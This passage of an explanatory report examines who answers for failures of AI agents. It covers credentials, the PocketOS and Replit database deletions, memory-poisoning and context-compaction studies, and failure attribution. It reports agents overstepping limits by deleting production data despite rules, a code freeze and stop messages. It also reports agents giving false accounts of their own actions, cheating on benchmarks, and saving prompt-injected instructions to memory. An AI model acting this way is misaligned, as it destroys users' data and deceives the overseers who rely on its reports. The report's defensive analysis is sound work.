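| Who issues it | Connected service, at a customer's request | Connected service, after the user consents | Deploying organisation's administrator |
| Who limits it | Customer, from the options the service offers | Developer requests permissions and the user narrows them | Administrator, by choosing a role |
| Who stores it | Application developer or deploying organisation | Application developer | Agent platform or the organisation's login system |
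| Who can revoke it | Customer or connected service | User or connected service | Administrator |

Framework providers rarely issue or limit credentials, but they influence whether the model can read them. Strands Shell and Anthropic's hosted agents keep keys out of the agent's reach, while a framework that runs commands on a developer's laptop may expose every key saved there.

Permissions for people and for tokens can also differ. Railway customers can use access groups to limit which projects each employee sees, but Railway's *Access groups* warns that turning them on does not change what a workspace token can reach. A company that restricted its employees' access but overlooked its tokens would leave its agents with the old permissions.

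### The confused deputy

A program can hold a valid credential and still use it for the wrong person. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a folder that held its owner's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

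The shop's support agent becomes a confused deputy when the fraudster's delivery notes lead it to issue a refund the fraudster has no power to issue.

The usual remedy is to make each request with the permissions of the person behind it. If the agent looked up orders with the customer's delegated login, it could not see other customers' orders, whatever the delivery notes contained. The connected service has to offer such a login, and the application developer has to use it instead of one key for all customers.

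A delegated login gives much less protection when the person delegating has wide permissions. Suppose the shop's manager lets an agent use her account to sort complaints. Anyone who writes a complaint can then try to make the agent do whatever the manager can do. David C advises lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. That would help, but the developer would have to write code that switches credentials partway through a task.

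### The PocketOS deletion

A credential can also cause great damage even when no attacker is involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depend on.

Most of the account comes from what PocketOS's founder posted on X on Saturday 25 April (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). He was angry with his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers, but Railway, which hosted the database, later confirmed the central facts about the token and the request. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also dates it to 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database*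 (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a database's files. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

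Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also had permission to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the production volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds and there was no confirmation step. He said Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

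On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

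Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper told ABC News his staff restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday according to Leib, or on Monday according to Farrant. Either way, the rental businesses spent much of a weekend without data that Railway needed only half an hour to restore, so Railway also has to answer for how long it took the problem to reach someone who could fix it.

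Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, and news coverage emphasized it. But a model writes such text because a user asks for it, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, and Crane says they match both Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's.

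### How the companies responded

Railway gave two different explanations. In the statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token that called a "legacy endpoint", an old route into Railway's systems without the company's usual delay on deletions. A Railway employee was more forthcoming in a blog post a few days after the incident (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). He explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect at once. He also conceded that narrower tokens existed but that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

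Railway already knew that the two routes differed. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API request and asked for help (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee did not call the route old or mention the off-site disaster backups that Railway described after the PocketOS case.

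After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf confirmed the new grace period.

Some of Railway's other reassurances are less convincing. The blog post promotes Guardrails, a feature whose two policies at the time restricted public web domains and public network connections. Neither would have stopped the deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, where users log in through a browser, choose which projects to share and keep no tokens on disk. These are improvements, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so having a fixed set of tools does not support his claim that it cannot "go rogue" there.

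Railway's built-in agent may have made such a mistake. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says he asked it to analyse a connection error and it deleted the disk with his data. Nobody from Railway replied in that thread, so this is only one customer's account. His claim conflicts with Abdelwahab's assurance that the agent asks the user to review every destructive operation.

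Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly in the days after the deletion. ABC News asked both companies for comment and reported that neither replied, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either. Leib's article says Cursor has adopted new guardrails, but the blog post it cites describes changes to Railway.

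Cursor had advertised protection against this kind of accident. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands or tool calls that could "alter or destroy production environments". But in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff explains that one of the product's protections covers only the tools that edit files, not commands that the agent runs in a terminal. PocketOS's agent contacted Railway with a terminal command, so that protection would not have applied.

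Crane's post leaves out whether Cursor was set to require his approval before running terminal commands. If it was, either someone approved the request or the approval step failed. If PocketOS had turned approval off, it had given up one of the few chances to stop the agent.

### Which controls were missing

Cursor publishes the software that runs the agent's tool calls and the product its customers use, so in this case it was both the framework provider and the application developer. PocketOS was the deploying organisation, and Railway was the connected service.

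| Layer | Control that was missing | Who could have added it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reliable obedience to the rule against destructive commands | Anthropic | No announced change in the coverage at the time |
| Agent product | An effective block or approval step before the request | Cursor, or PocketOS through its settings | No announced change in the coverage at the time |
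| Customer's files | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | PocketOS | Crane advised other customers to check their tokens |
| Token | A limit to managing domains, and a clear warning about its reach | Railway | Railway promised to make each token's reach obvious |
| Deletion request | A delay or a separate approval | Railway | A 48-hour delay |
| Backups | A recent copy that PocketOS could restore itself | PocketOS or Railway | Delayed deletion of backups |

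A safeguard in any one of several rows might have prevented the loss, so it is hard to say how much each party contributed. Railway's handling of the deletion request is the hardest to defend, because it already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, had recently seen a customer lose data without such a delay, and extended the delay to everyone within days of the PocketOS incident.

Besides a delay, Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an email or text message, and to offer tokens that customers can limit by operation. He also wants them to publish recovery times and store backups away from the original data. His most persuasive point is that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the connected service has to enforce the limits.

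One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would achieve little, because an agent can type a name too. A message to a person's phone would work better but would also hold up the scripts that companies use to manage their servers. The advantage of a delay is that Railway does not need to know whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

Delays do not suit every action, though. The shop could hold refunds for 48 hours, but honest customers would have to wait for their money. Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had erased data with a command inside the database and cited the PocketOS recovery when asking for help. A reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

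Railway has since added better recovery options for customers who plan ahead. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a continuous archive in a separate storage bucket, from which a customer can restore a database to a chosen moment. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) reports that people and agents can now start such a restore from the command line without changing the original database. The same update lets agents connect to Railway's MCP server with the user's existing command-line login, which may let them do everything that login allows.

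### Was PocketOS at fault?

Many readers blamed the customer, PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that users on X thought the company should not have trusted an agent with important work. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argued that the agent "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unlimited permissions. He asks in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) why anyone would give an agent production credentials without an automatic cut-off. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also attributes the loss partly to the decision to give the agent access to production.

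That last description is not quite right, because by Crane's account nobody gave the agent the token. PocketOS assigned it a task in staging, and it found the token in another file. However, a coding agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can usually read the files there, so leaving a token among them has much the same effect as handing it over. Someone replying to sungkhum makes this point, saying that other customers should be fine if they don't keep a production key "in a random file".

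Crane answers that he did not know what the token could do. He had created it for a minor job, Railway's process gave no warning, and he says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production data. Railway's admission about its token choices supports his account.

He goes too far in saying that every Railway token has unlimited power, since a project token works in only one environment. But he is right that customers could not limit a token to one kind of operation, so even a project token for the production environment might have been able to delete that environment's volume. The documentation was also clearer than he suggests. An older version of Railway's *Public API Reference* stated that a personal token has access to "all your resources" and told customers not to share it. Railway now also tells them to choose the narrowest token that meets their needs.

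PocketOS should answer for where it kept the token and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Railway documents that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane himself quotes the page. But these are ordinary mistakes by a small company. Railway was in a better position to guard against them because it knew what every token could do, and a warning on the token creation page would have reached every customer who made one. Whether PocketOS could recover its losses from any supplier depends on its contracts and the law.

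### Replit, where one company ran most of the stack

Agents had deleted databases before. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported in March that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had lost his database while using Claude Code to update a website. In an earlier case, from July 2025, one company supplied both the agent and the platform it worked on, which makes the case a useful comparison.

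Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. Its false answer is another reason to be careful with an agent's account of its own actions.

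Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never be possible. He did not blame Lemkin for testing an agent on live data. Replit started automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for undoing changes and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

Masad had nobody else to blame, at least for the connection between the agent and the database, because Replit had built it. That also meant Replit could remove it for all its customers. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, neither Railway nor Cursor could change both what Railway's tokens allowed and how Cursor's agent handled a token it came across. Masad's public admission also cost Replit less than agreeing to pay would have, and the company's later terms still left users with much of the cost of failure.

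PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the agent crossed from there into production with a token that worked in both. Separate databases alone would not have protected PocketOS. The credentials have to be separate too, and an agent working in one environment must not be able to read the keys to the other.

### When the host loses the keys

Customers can also lose credentials through no fault of their own. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway and stole application secrets that customers had stored there. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, estimate that the theft affected at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. They believe the attacker wanted AI service keys to sell.

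The attacker first escaped part of the isolation around Railway's build system, which turns customers' code into running applications. This exposed a credential that Railway intended only for build work, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client and let the attacker read the records of other builds, including some customer-supplied secrets. Railway's own credential, like PocketOS's token, could do far more than its owner intended.

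In its first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), Railway told customers to replace every secret they had stored with the company. But Railway had also paused deployments, so customers could not yet release new versions of their applications. It asked AI providers to revoke the exposed keys, which they could do without waiting for each customer. The thieves still ran up $740,000 in fraudulent charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).

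Replacing a key does not always disable the stolen one. Datta warns Prisma's customers that the old password still works after they create a new connection string, and that the company's command for rotating a connection is not enough by itself. A developer who followed Railway's advice but only created a new string would have left the thief with full access to the database.

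## Who answers for what an agent remembers between steps?

An old password that still works is an example of state that outlasts its purpose. Later steps also depend on the rest of an agent's state, so an attack or a mistake can do damage long after the conversation where it began.

### Five kinds of state

| Kind of state | In the refund example | Where it usually is | Who writes the code that saves and restores it | Who controls the storage |
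|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running conversation | The customer's messages and the order lookup | The application's working memory, or a hosted service | Framework provider | Application developer or platform operator |
| Saved checkpoints | A refund that is waiting for a clerk | A database | Framework provider | Application developer or platform operator |
| Long-term memory | A note that a customer prefers email | A separate, searchable database | Framework provider or the maker of a memory library | Application developer or platform operator |
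| Remembered approvals | A clerk's permission to look up orders without asking again | A settings file or a checkpoint | Framework provider or application developer | Whoever runs the application |
| Cached credentials | The payment company's key | Settings on the server, or a store for secrets | Application developer or platform operator | Application developer, deploying organisation or host |

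LangGraph, one of LangChain's agent libraries, has separate components for the second and third kinds. LangChain explains that a checkpointer saves snapshots of one conversation so that the agent can recover from a crash or wait for a person's approval. A store keeps information that later conversations can use. The simplest checkpointer loses everything when the program restarts, so LangChain tells developers to connect a database for a live product. Developers must also delete old checkpoints or set a retention policy. LangChain's Agent Server manages the storage for developers who use it.

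The framework provider usually writes the code for conversations, checkpoints and memory, and the developer often controls the database. But most of the contents come from customers, connected services and the model.

### When loading saved data is dangerous

Software saves an object from a running program by converting it to text or bytes, which it later uses to rebuild the object. LangChain's core library marks its own saved objects with a special key, then rebuilds the marked pieces and leaves the rest as plain data. In December 2025, LangChain disclosed that its saving functions did not check whether ordinary data already contained that key, so an outsider could disguise data as one of the library's own objects. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), which contains LangChain's explanation, rates the flaw, CVE-2025-68664,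 "critical".

In the support agent, an attack could start with the fraudster's delivery notes, which lead the model to put the disguised object in the extra fields that accompany its reply. The library then saves the reply and loads it again. Some versions of its streaming functions do this just to show an answer as the model writes it. The object refers to an environment variable, a server setting that often holds a key. Under the old default, the library filled in the variable's value, so the shop's payment key could end up in the conversation data. An attacker could also make the library create certain objects from LangChain's own packages, some of which contact the network or open files when created.

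LangChain corrected the saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core library. It also changed three defaults for loading.

| When the library loads saved data | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects it rebuilds | Any suitable object from LangChain's trusted packages | Only objects on an approved list |
| Secrets in environment variables | Filled in automatically | Filled in only if the developer asks |
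| Jinja2 templates, which can run Python code | Allowed | Blocked |

LangChain accepted that the new defaults would break some applications. Most developers only had to upgrade, but those who relied on the old behaviour had to re-enable it themselves.

LangChain was clearly accountable for this flaw. Several of the affected functions save and load data internally, so developers could be exposed without choosing to load anything. Developers who loaded only data their own application had saved were also exposed. The case also meets LangChain's test for accepting a prompt injection report, because the attack exploits a flaw in framework code. But one of the changes went beyond fixing a mistake, because the library had filled in secrets by design. LangChain could have called that expected behaviour and told developers to be careful.

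A later flaw in LangGraph depended more on the developer. Loading a checkpoint could run an attacker's code, but only if the attacker had already changed the saved data, for example by breaking into the database. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), LangGraph's maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit this in existing deployments and described the fix in version 1.0.10 as a way to limit the damage after a break-in. Whoever runs the database should answer for the break-in, and the framework provider for whether the intruder can then take over the application and its cloud credentials.

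An intruder may be able to manipulate an agent by altering a saved conversation, without running any code. A saved conversation labels each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and the model gives system messages the most trust. Microsoft warns that restored sessions are untrusted input because someone with access to the storage could change those labels. The fraudster's delivery notes, saved as a tool result, could be relabelled as a system message, and the model could then treat them as the developer's instructions. Microsoft makes developers responsible for securing the storage, though a framework provider could also sign each saved session so the library could detect changes.

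### When one customer's data reaches another

Long-term memory can also leak without an attack. LangChain's *Stores* describes data that is "accessible from any thread", meaning from any conversation. This lets the support agent recognise a returning customer. But if the software firm saves every customer's address under the same heading, the agent could give one customer's address to another.

The library cannot determine which conversations belong to the same person, so the developer has to specify this. Amazon likewise makes its customers match sessions to users. A framework provider could still require the developer to name a memory's owner or mark it as shared before the framework saves it, much as it could require a choice about approvals.

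### Planted memories

Prompt injection becomes more serious when an agent saves the attacker's text. Suppose an attacker writes in an email that the agent's user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the instruction as the user's preference and leak every later invoice too.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some as long as 60 sessions, and ran them with five open-source memory systems. In the main tests, they added only one malicious text, to a tool result in the first session. Each later session started with a fresh conversation, so the text could influence the agent only through memory.

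The table gives the results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one type of task. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, another model repeatedly rewrote the text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Text entered memory | Later tasks in which the system retrieved it | Sequences with at least one later attack | Sequences with a later attack, using rewritten text |
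|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |

Design explains some of the differences. Mem0 extracts facts from each session instead of saving the whole session, which may be why it often left the malicious text out. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but usually returned only short statements about how things are related. In one case the researchers inspected, those statements omitted the attack. The systems also return different amounts of text, so the experiment compares complete products rather than single features.

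The text did not reliably become harmless with age. In sequences that mixed types of task, agents with Letta still carried out the attack in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, although the rate fell for the other four systems. First filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations helped. Letta's rate dropped to zero, but 45% of the sequences with Memora still included an attack.

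These results suggest that the choice of memory system is a security decision. The application developer usually makes that choice, perhaps after comparing only cost and accuracy. The maker of the memory system decides what the software saves and retrieves. CoSAI's eight roles do not include a separate one for this maker, which would probably count as a framework provider.

The model provider also has some influence over what an agent remembers. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in documents could make assistants save false memories about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. After the model has replied, some products use a separate program to decide what to save, so resistance in the main model may not be enough.

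The simplest defence is for the developer to save less. The support agent does not need to remember anything from delivery notes, and if ordinary code allows only a few fields into memory, such as a customer's preferred language, most planted instructions cannot be saved.

### Instructions that disappear

Agents can also lose state they need. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches that limit, many frameworks have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Anything the summary leaves out no longer affects the agent unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

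Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, described such a loss in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it.

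Yue called this a "rookie mistake" (Fortune, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists OpenClaw's developers, including Peter Steinberger, as the alleged developers and Yue as both a deployer and a victim. Yue was too hard on herself, because although relying on a written instruction to protect a real inbox was risky, few users would expect an instruction to stop applying because the inbox is large. The agent's developers decided when and how to shorten the conversation, so they were better able to prevent the loss.

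In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and the same kind of instruction, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary had omitted the instruction.

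When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, so a better summary would have reduced the problem but not removed it. If the developer instead sets an approval requirement in the software, it stays outside the conversation, where compaction cannot delete it and the model cannot ignore it.

Newer models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The framework asked the model to keep any constraints when it summarized its context, but on average the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but they started before the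 first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, about 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from the files it has written, but the other two, which limit what the agent may do, may exist only in the conversation.

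Framework providers could fix much of this. Wang and colleagues extracted users' constraints and stored them separately from the summary, which raised the share that survived from an average of 17% to more than 90%. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method, called pinning, and describes an attack in which an outsider influences the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. Application developers could add such protection themselves, but each would have to solve the same problem in code that the framework provider wrote.

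Yue's failed attempts to stop the agent are a separate matter. CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to allow immediate human intervention, and a message that the agent may read and ignore does not meet that requirement. CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for building the stop mechanism and the organisation accountable for the rules and training that go with it.

### Weeks between cause and harm

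Suppose that in March the fraudster writes in the delivery notes that the shop refunds late parcels without review, and the support agent saves this as shop policy. In May an honest customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent refunds her without the usual check. Her conversation contains nothing suspicious, because the attack happened in March.

An investigator would have to find the saved policy, trace it back to the delivery notes and work out which controls existed in March. By May, the software firm may have upgraded the framework and changed the model, so tests on the current version may not show how the text entered memory. The shop may also have hired a different firm, which took over a database of memories it didn't create. That firm would be responsible for the agent's behaviour in May, even though its predecessor made the mistake that caused it.

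Copies make the search harder still. Yang and colleagues found that agents often saved the planted text again in new entries after acting on it. With the rewritten texts, between 37% and 63% of the tasks in which a system retrieved the attack involved only the original entries, and the rest involved at least one later copy. Deleting the March entry might therefore leave the false policy in place, and the entry that led to the May refund might look like the agent's own note.

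LangChain's corrected saving functions protect only what an application saves after the upgrade, so its database could still contain disguised objects saved earlier. This is a good reason to make loading stricter too, as LangChain did.

Developers could make such cases easier to investigate by recording where each memory came from, when the agent saved it and which versions of the model and framework were running. Copies of a memory would need to carry the same details. Framework providers are well placed to add this, because their code saves the memories and already has most of the information.

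### What to keep and what to delete

CoSAI divides the duties for stored information among several parties:

- Application developers limit the agent's memory and searches to the minimum data its task needs.
- The deploying organisation decides which categories of information agents may use or keep across sessions.
- The organisation's governance staff decide whether session logs are records that it must retain for a set period.
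- Platform providers supply settings that control how long logs last.

CoSAI notes that even an agent's intermediate reasoning and tool-call history may count as records under data regulations. The shop has to decide whether they do, because it knows which rules apply to its business. The software firm can then set the retention period, but it should not have to guess it.

The duty to supply log controls fits hosted platforms better than libraries. If the software firm runs LangGraph with its own database, there may be no platform provider with control over the agent's records. The firm then has to build the deletion process itself, as LangChain's advice about old checkpoints implies.

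These four duties also cover how much data to keep and for how long, but not whether the data is genuine, so a short, false refund policy could satisfy every limit. CoSAI's general requirement that framework providers manage state securely might cover planted memories and lost instructions, but the document does not specify what providers must do.

Privacy and accountability then conflict. CoSAI wants agents to remember as little as possible, but it also wants records of each tool call and its arguments, the agent's reasoning where available, and any attempts to exceed its limits. It asks for comprehensive logs for the most autonomous agents. Microsoft tells developers never to log full messages in production because they can contain personal information. A developer who follows that advice may be unable to show later what the fraudster's notes said.

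Separating memory from logs would resolve part of the conflict. The support agent can work with very little memory while the shop keeps a fuller log that the agent cannot read and only a few employees can open. Deleting a planted memory would then stop the harm without destroying the evidence of how the memory got there.

The log would still contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop could remove these and keep only the source, time and software version of each entry. That might be enough to identify the party whose control failed, but not to prove what the text said. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect customers' privacy, but an investigator looking into the May refund would find no record of what happened in March.

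## Can fault be traced through the layers afterwards?

If the shop had kept everything, an investigator in May could still read the delivery notes from March. Those records would help the investigator find out what happened, using logs that several companies hold. Somebody would still have to decide which party's contribution counts as the cause, and even a perfect log may not settle that.

### The records an investigator needs

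CoSAI lists six kinds of record that an agent should produce but does not say who may see them. In the refund case, several parties would hold the records.

| Record | What it would show | Who usually holds it | Who usually cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity and session | Which agent asked for the refund, and in which conversation | Software firm, or the operator of a hosted platform | Payment company, which sees only the shop's credential |
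| Tool calls with arguments | The order, the amount and the card | The same parties; the payment company also logs the request it received | Publisher of an open-source framework |
| Model's reasoning, if available | What the model wrote before making the request | Model provider, which may share only part of it | Shop and payment company |
| Messages between agents | What one agent told another to do | Whoever runs each agent | Anyone outside those companies |
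| Human overrides | Whether a clerk stopped or changed an action | Software firm or shop | Model provider |
| Attempts to exceed limits | Earlier requests that a control refused | Whoever runs the control | Most of the other parties |

The shop may have no right to see the records it needs. CoSAI's minimum evidence from a framework provider consists of documents about how the agent behaves and how people can override it, plus an independent security audit. These describe the product in general rather than recording a particular run. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, while another company controls the log of the earlier tool call that mattered. Before anything goes wrong, the shop should therefore have a right to see the logs written into its contracts.

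CoSAI asks for tool calls and their arguments to be logged but does not mention the results. The log might record that the agent looked up order 4417 but not the delivery notes that came back, unless "session context", which CoSAI does not define, includes them. CoSAI's list also leaves out the versions and settings in use at the time.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked which component was at fault and at which step. A model that could search the complete records identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the text each component had received and the description of the system's setup, it scored about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3%, but an investigator can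 do this only if the old versions still work.

CoSAI asks for more evidence as agents become more independent. If a person starts every action, ordinary logs and a list of permitted tools are enough. If the agent acts after approval or under supervision, the organisation also needs evidence that the approvals or guardrails work, and must test the override every quarter. If the agent acts alone, the organisation must also test its off switch every month or after each deployment. Dated test results would help trace fault for the May refund, because they would show which controls worked in March.

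Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping layered logs, with cryptographic checks that reveal tampering and different access for different people. They would judge the system by whether developers, regulators, customers and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data.

### Why not ask the agent?

The Replit and PocketOS cases give reasons to distrust an agent's account of what it did, which an investigator may be tempted to ask for if the logs are missing.

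*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in agents that the researchers could observe closely. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents built on OpenClaw, which ran the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with email, persistent memory and the ability to run any command, and talked to people on Discord. The study describes eleven failures, which show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

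In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because its mail software was only partly set up. It offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and she confirmed twice. Ash wiped its local mail setup, lost access to its email and reported that the secret was gone. But its owner could still see the message in the mailbox at Proton, the email provider, and had to reinstall the mail software himself.

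An investigator who trusted Ash's report would have recorded a successful deletion. The next day, Ash published a post presenting the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests. Shapira and colleagues argue that false reports from an agent are riskier than a chatbot's mistakes, because people and other software may base later decisions on them. A log that the framework records as it runs each call is better evidence, because the model does not write it.

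People's accounts can be unreliable too. The researchers say in their discussion that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", which is more than their case report describes.

### Can a model find the mistake?

Reading long logs takes people many hours, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the record of a failed task and identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure. In these studies, an "agent" is usually one role within a larger system, such as planning or browsing the web.

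*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of tracing fault. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours marking the mistakes. The best method at the time identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases, but no method tested found the exact step in more than 14.2%.

Newer models do much better on short runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When in October. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 1,140 much longer runs. The table gives the best score in each column, and these scores sometimes come from different models or methods.

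| Test | Failed runs | Average length | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 22 steps | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, October 2026 | 63 | 9 steps | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When, long runs, October 2026 | 28 | 29 steps | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| LongRCA Bench, full set | 1,140 | 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |
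| LongRCA Bench, smaller set | 200 | About 160 steps | 64.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.5% (Kimi K3) |

The percentages from October imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

In LongRCA Bench, the mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly room price as the price of two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging total. The researchers' own method summarises the log in sections, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and checks whether the error was already in the instructions that a step received. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in 24.1% of the full set, compared with 13.2% for the best older method. It identified the correct role in 51.1%, which is less impressive because always naming the most common role for each source of tasks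 would have scored 40.3%.

Checking the instructions matters for accountability because it shows whether an agent made a mistake or followed a mistaken order. Some proposals would legally require companies to keep records of these instruction handoffs. When the researchers removed the handoff evidence, step-level accuracy fell from 28.0% to 24.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

People also disagree about where these long runs went wrong. When two of the LongRCA annotators independently marked the same run, they chose the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their steps were more than 20 apart. Agreement is higher on shorter runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on customer service tasks averaging 29 steps, but only 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120. The shop's refund conversations are more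 like the customer service tasks, so investigators could probably agree on where one went wrong.

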